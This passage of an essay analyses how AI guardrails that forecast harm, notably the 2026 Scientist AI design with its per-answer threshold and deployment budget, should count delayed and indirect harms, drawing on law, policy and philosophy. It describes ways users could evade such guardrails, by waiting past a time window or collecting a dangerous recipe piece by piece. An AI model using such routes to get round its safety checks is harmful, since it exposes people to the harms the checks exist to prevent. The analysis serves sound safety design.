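To keep the total at 10%, the threshold for each step would have to be about 0.42%.

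A guardrail that based its forecasts on the most pessimistic of many plausible theories rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When it used only the most probable theories, it rejected few arms and explosions were common.

The experiment tests how immediate risks add up, but not how well a time window catches delayed harm. If pulling an arm had caused harm two steps later, a guardrail that checked only for harm in the current step would have allowed the pull.

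### A budget for the whole deployment

The 2026 Scientist AI paper has a separate limit for accumulated risk, called A_safe. The threshold α applies to one answer at a time, while A_safe applies to everything the system does while deployed. It limits how much the guarded system may raise the log-odds of H compared with a system that always abstains:

logit P(H | guarded system) − logit P(H | constant abstention) ≤ A_safe

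If H has a 1% chance of happening without the system and A_safe is 0.7, the whole deployment may raise that chance to about 2%.

Bengio and colleagues say that keeping every answer below α does not guarantee that the total stays below A_safe. Designers have to check the total separately or assume it stays below that limit. If the deployment has a definite end, they can divide A_safe among the answers, either equally or through a running budget. For example, if A_safe were 0.7 and the added log-odds simply summed, the designers of a system that gives 1,000 answers could set α at 0.0007, which would let each answer raise the odds of H by at most 0.07%. The toxin answer added 3.75, more than five times the limit for all 1,000 answers combined.

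The risks that separate answers add may not simply sum. Each half of a recipe may add no danger on its own, while the two together are deadly. The guardrail can catch this if it considers the earlier answer when it checks the later one. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must first establish how the risks of separate answers combine, and they leave the details of a running budget to future work.

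If the deployment has no end, any fixed allowance per answer can eventually add up to more than the budget. Designers could allot half the budget to the first year, a quarter to the second and so on, but users in the tenth year would then share about a thousandth of it.

A budget also works better with a time window, because without one the count of harms is never final. If a system runs for one year with a five-year window for each answer, its operators can make a final count after six years and compare it with the forecast.

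### Harm after the deadline

The main objection to a fixed window is that it ignores any harm that occurs after the window ends, such as the lung disease from the loft insulation. Proposals to give AI agents time-bounded goals face the same objection, since any guarantee of acceptable outcomes lasts only until the goal's deadline.

A deadline could favour answers that postpone harm. When a forecast affects its own outcome, more than one forecast may be accurate if released, and Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to choose the one that gives the lowest probability of H. If H is "the bank fails within a year", the scaffold would choose a forecast that delays the failure until month thirteen over one that leads to a smaller chance of failure in month eleven.

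The deadline also treats harms differently when they fall only days apart. With a one-year window and a 1% limit, the guardrail would withhold an answer with a 2% chance of killing someone on day 364 but release one with a 50% chance of killing someone on day 366. In practice, uncertainty about dates makes the cutoff less abrupt. Suppose an answer has a 2% chance of causing a death, and the forecast date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 days. If the curve centres on the deadline, half the risk counts and the estimate is 1%. If it centres 60 days earlier, the estimate is 1.7%, and if 60 days later, 0.3%. The cutoff is still abrupt when the date is known, as with an election or a timer.

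People who want to misuse an answer can wait until the window has passed. If it is one year, they can plan a poisoning for month thirteen. A good Predictor makes this worse, because its estimate will fall when a user shows signs of patience. Someone who mentions a family reunion in two years might get a recipe that the guardrail would block for someone in a hurry. A budget that resets after each conversation or each month has a similar weakness, since a patient user can collect the recipe one piece at a time.

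### Counting steps towards harm

One reply is to make H include early events that lead to the harm, so that it covers "a user obtains a lethal dose of the toxin" as well as "someone dies of it". The patient poisoner would then trigger H on acquiring the toxin, however long they kept it in the freezer. In the insulation example, H could include breathing in a dangerous amount of dust, which happens decades before the disease.

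In the 2026 paper's example about human oversight, losing the ability to shut down an AI may not injure anyone that day, but it removes a way to prevent later injuries. If H includes this loss of control, the guardrail doesn't have to predict every disaster that might follow.

The oldest shields rely on a similar idea. They classify a state as unsafe once the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding disaster. Heck and colleagues explain that blocking every move into such a state keeps the agent safe indefinitely, even though the shield checks only the next move. But these shields allow no risk, so they may block most actions.

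Wang and colleagues adapt this to systems where some risk is unavoidable. Their controller keeps track of F, the probability of staying safe over a long window, and limits how quickly F may fall. If the required minimum is 1 − ε, a simple version of the rule is

expected change in F per unit of time ≥ −k × (F − (1 − ε))

where k is a positive constant. When F is well above the minimum, the controller may take some risk. As F approaches the minimum, it may take less, and at the minimum it must keep F from falling on average. Wang and colleagues prove that if F starts above the minimum, its expected value never drops below it. The controller only has to check the immediate change, but someone still has to calculate the long-term probability.

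Researchers studying side effects have already faced the problem of delayed effects. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty called stepwise relative reachability, which penalises an agent when its action makes other states of the world harder to reach than if it had done nothing at that step. If the penalty compares only the immediate results, it can miss a vase that the agent pushes off a high balcony. One step later the vase is still whole and the agent might still catch it. By the time it breaks, doing nothing would also end with a broken vase, so the agent gets no penalty. They solved this by simulating both cases further into the future, with the agent doing nothing more, and comparing the results, which works only if the simulation runs long enough for the vase to land.

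Alexander Turner and colleagues later proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. An agent that burns its only ladder gets a penalty at once, even if no goal requires the ladder until much later.

Including early events in H makes the guardrail stricter unless designers raise the threshold. If 5% of people who breathe in the dust become ill, a 1% limit on illness corresponds to a 20% limit on exposure. Keeping the 1% limit for exposure would make the guardrail twenty times as strict. Designers also need to know which early events lead to harm, and for a new material they may find out only when people become ill.

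### Moving windows and yearly limits

Wang and colleagues consider two kinds of window for a controller: a rolling window that always extends the same distance ahead, and one that counts down to a fixed date. A countdown to the end of the deployment would be a poor choice for a guardrail, because an answer given on the last day would get only a one-day window, while a rolling window would still have its full length.

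Operators could also use a rolling window to reassess answers they have already released, and then warn users, help repair a software flaw or stop giving related answers. This works only if the harm enters the window early enough for these steps to help. With a five-year window, lung disease that appears in year thirty doesn't enter the window until year twenty-five, long after the homeowner has breathed in the dust.

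A yearly limit makes the length of the window matter less. "No more than one catastrophe per thousand years", for example, means roughly 0.1% a year. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the average probability per year over a window of T years is

(1 − exp(−λT)) / T

This is close to λ when λT is small. The table uses the constant and fading hazards from earlier, which both start at 0.002 a year.

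| Time window | Constant hazard: average per year | Fading hazard: average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.200% | 0.181% |
| 10 years | 0.198% | 0.086% |
| 50 years | 0.190% | 0.020% |
| 100 years | 0.181% | 0.010% |

With a limit of 0.15% a year, the guardrail withholds the constant-hazard answer for any window up to about three hundred years. But it releases the fading-hazard answer once the window exceeds about three years, because the average spreads the early danger over many low-risk years.

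Designers can avoid this by applying the limit to each year separately. The fading hazard then exceeds the limit in its first year, however long the window is. When a hazard is constant or fading, no later year is riskier than the first, so a one-year window leads to the same decision as a hundred-year one. But a yearly limit doesn't cap the total risk. A risk of 0.15% a year adds up to about 14% over a century, so designers would still need something like A_safe.

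The length of the window still matters for harms that become more likely with time, so designers can give different harms different windows. For example, H could be "attackers exploit the flaw within two years, or a user poisons someone within ten, or someone develops lung disease from the material within forty". Only the last part requires a forty-year forecast, and operators can check the others much sooner. But designers have to know roughly when each harm is likely to occur, and any harm they don't list has no window.

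## The case for counting causal steps and human choices instead of years

Designers could also ignore when a harm happens and look at how the answer led to it. A guardrail built this way would count the lung disease in year thirty but give little or no weight to the unpaid wages, which depended on many other people's decisions.

The argument starts from responsibility. A chemistry teacher who explains poisons to a class is not responsible for a murder that a former pupil commits, whether the pupil waits a day or twenty years, because the pupil decided to kill. Responsibility also weakens when a harm depends on a coincidence nobody could have expected. But if the teacher tells the class that a dangerous solvent is safe to handle, and a pupil who believes it develops cancer decades later, the delay does not excuse the teacher.

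Counting human choices also makes practical sense, because each person between an answer and a harm has a chance to prevent it. A shop can refuse to sell a chemical, and a neighbour can call the police. An AI that withholds everything someone might later misuse tries to prevent these harms before those people can act, with far less information about the case than they would have.

A rule based on causal distance also removes the advantage that a fixed time window gives to patient people. If someone keeps a toxin in the freezer until month thirteen, the harm falls outside a twelve-month window, but the delay adds no causal steps.

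### How courts limit responsibility for distant harm

American courts usually ask first whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. That test alone would put no limit on blame, since a murder would not have happened if the murderer's grandparents had never met. Courts therefore also require proximate cause, a connection close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

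Courts treat a harm as foreseeable if a reasonable person could have expected harm of that general kind. They treat conduct as a substantial factor if it contributed to the harm in more than a trivial way. An intervening act can break the causal chain between the conduct and the harm, but usually doesn't if the act was itself foreseeable.

In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court applied these ideas to a harm that began with information. A Los Angeles radio station had broadcast the whereabouts of a disc jockey who was driving around the area and offered a cash prize to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers in separate cars raced to find him at up to 80 miles an hour and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The court upheld the verdict against the station, even though the teenagers had chosen to drive recklessly, because the contest had created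 the danger that young listeners would race each other.

Time plays a smaller part in such cases, though judges do not always ignore it. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards helped a passenger onto a moving train and knocked loose a package of fireworks. The fireworks exploded, and a set of scales fell on a woman further along the platform. New York's highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three, because the guards could not have foreseen any danger to someone standing there. In dissent, Judge William Andrews listed considerations that bear on proximate cause, including foreseeability, the number of intervening causes, and remoteness in time and space. He admitted that the law "arbitrarily declines to trace a series of events beyond a certain point" and called this practical politics rather than logic.

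Designers who borrow the legal test therefore borrow a policy judgement that courts make after the event, when they trace one harm back along one path. A guardrail has to account for many possible paths before any harm has happened.

### Where current rules draw the line

Rules on dangerous research, AI and environmental review face the same problem. None of the rules discussed below sets a limit on how many years later a harm can occur and still count, but they differ in how close a connection to the harm they require.

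From 2012, US policy on "dual-use research of concern" covered biological research that could foreseeably produce knowledge or products that could be "directly misapplied" to cause serious harm. The word "directly" limited how indirect the harm could be. A method for making a virus spread more easily could qualify, but a basic discovery about cells would not if a weapon-maker would need years of further research to exploit it. A 2024 revision replaced "directly" with a test of whether someone could misuse the result with "no, or only minor, modification".

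That revision no longer applies. The White House science office approved a replacement on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier oversight relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy is based on the potential consequences of the research. The new policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes this as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as increasing its transmissibility or its resistance to treatment.

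These consequences come early in the chain. Reviewers can ask whether a virus would spread more easily without forecasting who might release it or when. Designers of a guardrail could do the same by writing the dangerous virus itself into H. The policy gives these designers little direct guidance, though. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy sets up a group to monitor AI in biology but does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects.

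The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including death and serious damage to property or the environment. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gives the example of a system that misreads a medical scan and so leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The harm counts even though the doctor's decision is an intervening act. Companies can apply this broad definition more easily because they use it to report harms that have already happened, whereas a guardrail that counted every indirect harm would have to consider every way an answer might lead to one.

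California and New York have written laws for developers of the most powerful AI models. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the main part of SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model "will materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, but the law does not specify which answers a model should withhold.

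New York's legislators tried several ways of treating intervening acts. An early draft from the New York State Senate attributed harm by another person to the developer only if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was stricter about causation. It required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the other person's conduct be reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities, and that the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

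Suppose a model's answer raises the chance that a user kills more than a hundred people from 1% to 30%, and the user then carries out the attack. The answer clearly made the attack more likely, so it meets the draft's test. Under the version that passed, a court might decide that a 30% chance does not make an attack a "probable" consequence.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and an amended law on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the earlier text, including the clause on intervening acts, and adopts California's phrase "materially contribute" without defining it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls both states' standard "broad". The New York law takes effect on 1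 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law still lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, so intervening acts may still come up in court.

The US Supreme Court took a narrower view of causation in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about an 88-mile railway from Utah's oil fields. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. A lower court had ruled that the agency reviewing the railway should have examined the extra drilling and refining it would encourage. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an agency does not have to study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, even if it can foresee those effects.

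The Court's opinion allows for effects of the project itself that appear years later or many miles away, such as pollution that runs into a river and harms fish downstream. By this reasoning, lung disease from the insulation would count, but harm from a factory that someone later built to make more insulation might not.

Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) accepts the Court's starting point, that review concerns the proposed project, but criticises the next step, in which a separate project "breaks the chain of proximate causation". Legal Planet's *The Seven County Case and the Limits of Causation Under NEPA* (2025) summarises an article, written before the ruling, that rejected "artificial limits" on the effects agencies must consider.

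The Court set its limit partly because other authorities, not the railway agency, regulate oil drilling and refining. That supports the practical argument for leaving later harms to other people, but only where those people exist and can act. Police may be able to stop a poisoner, but no authority can withdraw a dangerous recipe once it is public.

| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Connection it requires | Does another person's choice break the chain? |
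|---|---|---|---|
| US dual-use policy, 2012 | No | Someone could "directly" misapply the research | No |
| US high-risk research policy, 2026 | Yes | Research makes an agent more dangerous in a listed way | The test doesn't depend on later choices |
| EU serious incident | Yes | AI "directly or indirectly" leads to harm | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Model would "materially contribute" | Not automatically |
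| New York, version passed in 2025 | No, repealed | Substantial factor, probable consequence, preventable | Yes, unless all three conditions hold |
| New York, 2026 amendment | From January 2027 | Model would "materially contribute" | Not automatically |
| US environmental review after *Seven County* | Yes | Effect of the project itself | A separate project does |

### Direct and facilitated harm in Claude's constitution

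The AI company Anthropic applies a similar distinction to its Claude models' answers in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document it uses to train them. The document generally treats direct harms as worse than "facilitated harms that occur via the free actions of a third party". In its example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, even if both did wrong.

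The document says that the weight given to a possible harm depends on factors including its probability, its severity, how many people it affects, whether the information is freely available anyway, and whether Claude is the proximate cause. Causal distance therefore lowers a harm's weight. The list does not include how soon the harm would happen, so delay has no stated effect of its own.

A harm that depends on someone else's choice always carries some weight. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and to choose the best policy for responding to all of them. If they ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most are probably curious or want to stay safe, so Claude can explain what not to combine. But some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could use the answer to harm others.

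For the gravest harms, the document uses fixed prohibitions instead of weighing. One forbids "serious uplift" to people seeking biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons that could cause mass casualties. This prohibition applies even though all of these harms involve another person's choice.

Anthropic also says that Claude does not have to be the last line of defence, because the company and the businesses that use its models have other safeguards. It says that an unhelpful response is not automatically safe, whereas the 2026 Scientist AI paper assumes that abstaining is normally safe.

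### What it means for an answer to cause harm

These rules and documents leave people to judge what counts as a cause, but a guardrail that works by calculation needs a definition. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests one that uses a causal model, a network of variables in which an equation determines each variable from its direct causes. To find out what would have happened otherwise, one sets a single variable to a different value and recalculates every variable that depends on it.

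Every outcome in the model has a utility between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. The model also has a default utility, d, which represents what is normal in the situation. Suppose an event X = x leads to outcome o. The event causes harm if there is an alternative x′ that would have led to a different outcome o′, and

u(o) < d and u(o) < u(o′)

In the insulation example, suppose lung disease has a utility of 0.3, good health has 0.9, and the default utility is 0.8. The system answers, and the homeowner becomes ill. If the system had abstained, the homeowner would have chosen glass wool and stayed healthy. The answer caused harm because 0.3 is below both the default and the 0.9 that would have followed from abstaining.

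Neither condition refers to years, steps or other people's choices, so if the designers want any of these to limit responsibility, they must add that limit.

Under this definition, withholding an answer can also cause harm, as when a nurse asks about an antidote, gets no answer, and the patient dies. The 2026 guardrail cannot detect this harm because it measures added harm relative to withholding the answer, so the added harm of withholding is always zero.

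The definition has trouble when there is more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a poisoner can get the same recipe from either of two chatbots. If one had refused, the poisoner would have asked the other, so neither answer made a difference and, by the definition, neither caused the death. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the full definition of causation is more complicated. Courts have long faced this problem, for instance when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. They can hold whoever started each fire responsible if that fire was a substantial factor in the destruction.

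The California and New York laws partly solve this by excluding the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore point to a library book but not to a competitor's chatbot. The 2026 guardrail has no such restriction. If another chatbot would supply the recipe, withholding it barely lowers the probability of harm, so the guardrail releases the answer. If every company used the same guardrail, each system might release the recipe because the others would.

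### Counting links and measuring what survives

The simplest measure of causal distance is the number of links between answer and harm. Designers might count harm up to the third link and ignore the rest. But the number depends on how finely a model divides the chain. "The homeowner breathes in dust and becomes ill" is one link, but a doctor might describe the same disease in four: fibres lodge in the lungs, the tissue becomes inflamed, scars form and breathing fails.

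Dalrymple and colleagues note that the right level of detail depends on the safety requirement and on how people will use the AI. A more abstract model may be easier to check but less accurate. With a limit of three links, moving to the doctor's more detailed model would put the disease more than three links away, so a more accurate model would make the guardrail less safe.

Measuring how much influence survives avoids this. The influence of a link is the probability of the next event if the previous one happens, minus its probability if the previous one doesn't. If a journalist has a 40% chance of writing about a bank when a user posts a worrying forecast, and a 10% chance otherwise, the influence of that link is 0.3. In a single chain where each event depends only on the one before it, the influence of the first event on the last is the product of all the links. With five links of 0.3,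 this is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

The first event therefore raises the probability of the harm by about 0.24 percentage points. Suppose a more careful model splits one link in two, with the journalist first noticing the post and then deciding to write, and each new link has an influence of about 0.55. The chain now has six links instead of five, but the product stays about the same because 0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.3.

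A long causal chain can still have a strong influence. Five links with a probability of 0.99 each give a combined probability of 0.95. A short chain can also be weak, since a single link of 0.002 is less likely than five links of 0.3, which combine to about 0.0024. Many weak chains can add up to a strong influence. If an answer reaches 1,000 readers, and each independently has a 0.24% chance of causing a death that could not otherwise happen, the chance of at least one such death is about 91%.

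Surviving influence is a stable measure, but it makes causal distance mostly redundant as a separate rule. Summed over every path, it equals the probability of harm if the system answers minus the probability if it abstains, and the guardrail already calculates both. Steps and choices then matter only to the extent that they make the harm less likely, so a harm at the end of a long but reliable chain counts in full.

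Anyone who thinks responsibility itself weakens as harm passes through other people's choices needs a further discount, such as halving the added probability for each intervening choice. Suppose an answer adds 4 percentage points to the chance that a bank's customers can't pay their staff, through a user's post, a journalist's article and the depositors' withdrawals. Halved three times, that counts as 0.5 points, which is below a limit of 1 point, so the guardrail allows the answer. The toxin answer adds 29 points through one choice, which count as 14.5, so the guardrail still withholds it.

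Counting choices is less arbitrary than counting links, but the result still depends on how they are counted. If the depositors' withdrawals count as thousands of choices instead of one, the discount reduces the risk to practically nothing. The probability of harm also already reflects the chance that each person decides otherwise, so the discount lowers the estimate a second time for the same reason. That second reduction needs a moral justification, and people who want to count every foreseeable harm do not accept one.

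### Every misuse involves a choice

Under the strictest version of the rule, any free choice made after the answer breaks the causal chain. The toxin recipe would then count as adding no harm, because the user still has to decide to poison someone. The same applies to answers that help with bombs, fraud or cyberattacks, because someone has to choose to misuse them. The guardrail would prevent only accidents, and would no longer screen for the bioweapons and explosives that Bengio and colleagues listed in 2025.

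Designers could instead ignore the user's own choices and treat the causal chain as broken only when someone else makes a choice. The rule would then cover a user who poisons a relative. But if the poisoner had a friend ask the question, or waited for a blogger to publish the answer, the harm would fall outside H even though the victim would be no safer.

The legal answer is better. In *Weirum*, the listeners' choices did not break the causal chain because the station could have foreseen them. A guardrail that followed this principle would count misuse whenever the Predictor assigned it a high enough probability, and would exclude only strange or very unlikely choices. Designers could also adopt Anthropic's approach and give facilitated harm somewhat less weight in ordinary cases, but full weight when the possible harm is catastrophic.

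Dalrymple and colleagues describe a much more cautious option. Because people are hard to predict, a model can list each person's possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them, and the system has to be safe under every behaviour listed. If the list includes poisoning, the toxin recipe fails the test even if only one reader in a billion would use it. This standard might suit information about weapons of mass destruction, but it would be unworkable for ordinary knowledge, because some possible reader could stab someone after learning how to sharpen a kitchen knife.

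### When a better predictor foresees more

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends on how well the forecaster can predict. The radio station could expect a race but could not have named the driver who would die. A much better forecaster might trace an answer about soil bacteria through ten researchers' decisions to a weapon. As AI improved, harms that used to look like coincidences would become foreseeable, and a foreseeability test would excuse fewer of them.

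Whether the guardrail would then withhold more answers depends on what "foreseeable" means. If a harm counts as soon as the Predictor can describe a path to it, a better Predictor will describe more paths, and the guardrail will withhold more answers. Better forecasts can lead it to withhold either more answers or fewer if a harm counts only above a certain probability.

Suppose 5 out of 1,000 answers will each cause a death. A weak Predictor that uses only the overall rate gives every answer a 0.5% chance of causing a death, so a guardrail with a 1% limit releases them all. A perfect Predictor identifies the five, and the guardrail withholds only those. If 20 of the answers will each cause a death, the weak Predictor gives every answer a 2% chance and the guardrail withholds all 1,000, while with the perfect Predictor it withholds only the 20.

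Counting only harm that a well-informed human expert could have foreseen would keep the rule stable, but the guardrail would then release an answer that the Predictor had correctly identified as deadly if no human would have noticed the danger. American negligence law gives little support for ignoring the extra information, because it takes a person's special knowledge into account. A driver who knows that a junction is dangerous, for example, may have to take more care there than a stranger would.

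A stronger reason to discount long forecasts is that the model may be wrong. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a model has at most a 1% chance of being wrong at each step. A policy that provably meets a safety requirement for 50 steps in the model will then meet it in the real world with a probability of at least 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. These are steps in time, so the example is a reason to distrust forecasts of the distant future, but it gives no extra reason to discount a harm that passes quickly through many people's choices.

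### How people judge indirect harm

Experiments on moral judgement can help separate the effect of a longer chain from the effect of a lower probability. In *How Causal Structure, Causal Strength, and Foreseeability Affect Moral Judgments* (2022), Neele Engelmann and Michael Waldmann reported three studies, with more than 2,000 participants in total, comparing actions that led directly to an accidental harm with actions that led to it through intermediate events. Participants judged the indirect actions and the people who took them more leniently, but they also thought the indirect harms were less likely and harder to foresee. When the harms were equally likely and foreseeable, the length of the chain made little difference to their judgements.

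This favours measuring how much influence remains over counting links. It is less informative about intervening acts, because the harms were accidents that nobody along the way had chosen to cause.

Neeru Paharia and colleagues tested a case with a human intermediary in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009). Participants read about a drug company that sold a cancer drug for $3 a pill and made little profit on it. In one version, the company raised the price to $9. In another, it sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. People who read only one version judged the company more harshly for raising the price itself, even though patients paid less in that case. People who read both versions judged the sale more harshly.

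The second result suggests that people were lenient partly because they didn't notice the indirect harm. If designers set the discount for intervening acts by asking people about one case at a time, the discount may be larger than the same people would support after comparing the cases.

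## The case for counting every foreseeable harm, however late

An AI that ignores harm after a set date, or discounts harm that depends on other people's choices, leaves out harm that someone will suffer. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The wound hurts as much as it would have the next day, and burying the glass would have prevented it. By the same reasoning, a guardrail should give a death in forty years the same weight as a death tomorrow, as long as the Predictor can predict both.

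The 2025 Scientist AI proposal leans toward this view because it calls for guardrails that assess long-term harm. Bengio and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that people should carefully evaluate a risk before taking it when the harm would be extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown. They note that others have applied this principle to dangerous biological research and geoengineering.

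### Knowledge that nobody can take back

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) uses the term for risks that arise from spreading true information. A detailed recipe is the obvious case, but sometimes a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, is all a capable developer needs. Basic research can also be hazardous. Early work in quantum and particle physics laid the foundations for the bombs that killed perhaps 200,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though many of the physicists had entered the field for the joy of discovery. Bostrom argues that risks to humanity's survival can deserve concern even if unlikely and remote, because so much is at stake.

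Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Suppose that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Other physicists would have found the method themselves if he had kept quiet, and warning them would have spread it. If an AI released such an idea because nobody was likely to use it within five years, it could not withdraw the idea later.

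An answer also adds less harm if other people would independently make the same discovery, which is why Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best. Suppose a discovery creates 0.002 expected deaths a year forever, and other researchers would make it in five years. Answering now then adds five years of danger, or 0.01 expected deaths, even if deaths count however late they come. The delay may still be worthwhile. Bostrom wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones they protect against, and five years might be enough to develop a vaccine.

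Some disasters build up slowly through many small contributions. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, greenhouse gases accumulate for a long time with little visible effect, and then temperatures rise sharply. No single emitter does noticeable damage. If an AI explained a cheap, polluting process to a million firms, each answer might add a millionth of the damage and fall below any threshold for single answers. To catch such harms, designers need a running total like A_safe as well as a long time window.

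Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is sceptical that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, because he has seen no data showing such a trend. He also worries that policies designed around extreme cases may turn out badly. If Hanson is right, a guardrail that counts late harm would seldom have a catastrophe to prevent, but it would still have to account for the smaller harms that follow from almost everything.

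### The paralysis argument

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) argues that even a drive to the supermarket can cause deaths. The drive slightly delays other road users, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. That child grows up to drive, work and have children, which alters further conceptions. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably changed a conception once it has affected 700,000 days of people's lives in any way. Probably not every drive changes a conception, but each carries a significant risk of doing so.

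By one estimate, a typical American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three accidents in a thousand are fatal, which works out to roughly one fatal accident for every hundred drivers. Once a shopping trip has changed which people are born, and a few thousand of those people have become drivers, the trip has almost certainly led to deaths that would not otherwise have happened, and has probably prevented about as many.

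Many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. MacAskill and Mogensen show that this common view leads to trouble when combined with the facts about later births. Their argument has six premises:

1. Almost any act has many later effects, good and bad, that nobody can foresee in detail.
2. People have no more reason to expect these effects to be harmful than beneficial, or to expect more harm if they act than if they stay still.
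3. Causing harm is worse than allowing an equal harm.
4. The reason not to harm one person is stronger than the reason to give someone else an equal benefit.
5. Causing a benefit is not better than allowing one, or at least not by enough to make up the difference.
6. The unforeseen effects of an act matter far more in total than the foreseen ones.

It follows that people should do as little as possible, so that they allow later harms instead of causing them. MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd and shows that people who hold the common view must give something up.

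They support the fourth premise with a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A driver is racing to save five people from the tide, but can reach them only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must not continue, although doing so would save more lives. For the fifth premise, they imagine someone with a single vial of medicine, who could use it to save one life or let somebody else use it to save five. That person should clearly let the other use it, so saving a life personally can't count for much more than allowing someone else to save it.

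They combine the premises in a thought experiment about a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and the person who rolls gets a dollar either way. If a killing counts twice as much as a rescue, and each is equally likely, the expected value of a roll is ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −0.5. The dollar doesn't make up for that, so nobody should roll. But driving to the supermarket is like rolling many such dice in exchange for groceries.

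### A guardrail that would never answer

A guardrail can run into the same problem. Suppose the designers define H as "this answer causes a death, however late", meaning that someone dies who would have lived if the system had abstained. A user asks how long to boil an egg and leaves home a minute later than they would have without the answer. The Predictor estimates a 1% chance that this delay eventually changes who is born in a way that causes such a death.

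If the system abstains, there is no answer to cause a death, so the probability of H is zero by definition. Clipping raises this to, say, one in a million. The egg answer therefore adds 9.2 to the log-odds, thirteen times an α of 0.7, and the guardrail withholds it. The guardrail would also withhold the answer to almost any other question, because the Predictor can assign a probability to H without identifying who might die. The calculation leaves out deaths that result from withholding an answer and lives that the answer saves.

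The 2026 guardrail avoids this if H describes an event, such as "more than 50,000 people die on American roads in 2090", instead of something the answer causes. The egg answer may lead to some of those deaths and prevent others, but the Predictor has no basis for predicting more of one than of the other. The probability of H is therefore about the same with or without the answer, so the guardrail releases the answer. In the paralysis argument, by contrast, each death a person causes counts against them even if they prevent another.

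A threshold makes less difference. People in the paralysis argument must avoid any act whose harms outweigh its benefits on their weighting, whereas a guardrail allows some risk. A guardrail with a 5% limit on absolute probability would release the egg answer, which has a 1% risk. But an answer that reached millions of readers would almost certainly change enough births to cause a death, so no sensible threshold would allow it.

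Doing nothing is also less absurd for software than for a person, who would starve, but the people who needed the answers would suffer. Silence isn't neutral either, since a user who gets no answer about the egg may also leave home at a different time. MacAskill and Mogensen face a similar difficulty and admit that they aren't certain their argument supports sitting still. For example, if an earthquake throws you on top of someone who can't breathe under your weight, you kill them by staying where you are.

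A refusal can add to the danger. Bostrom warns that someone who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. If a system gives probabilities for nine poison recipes and "no prediction" for a tenth, a poisoner learns which one to investigate.

### Whether good and bad effects cancel out

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares the life of a pregnant woman, who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Lenman used the example to argue against consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. He reasoned that if all results count, nobody can know which acts are right. He thought people should ordinarily ignore effects that even a very conscientious person could not foresee.

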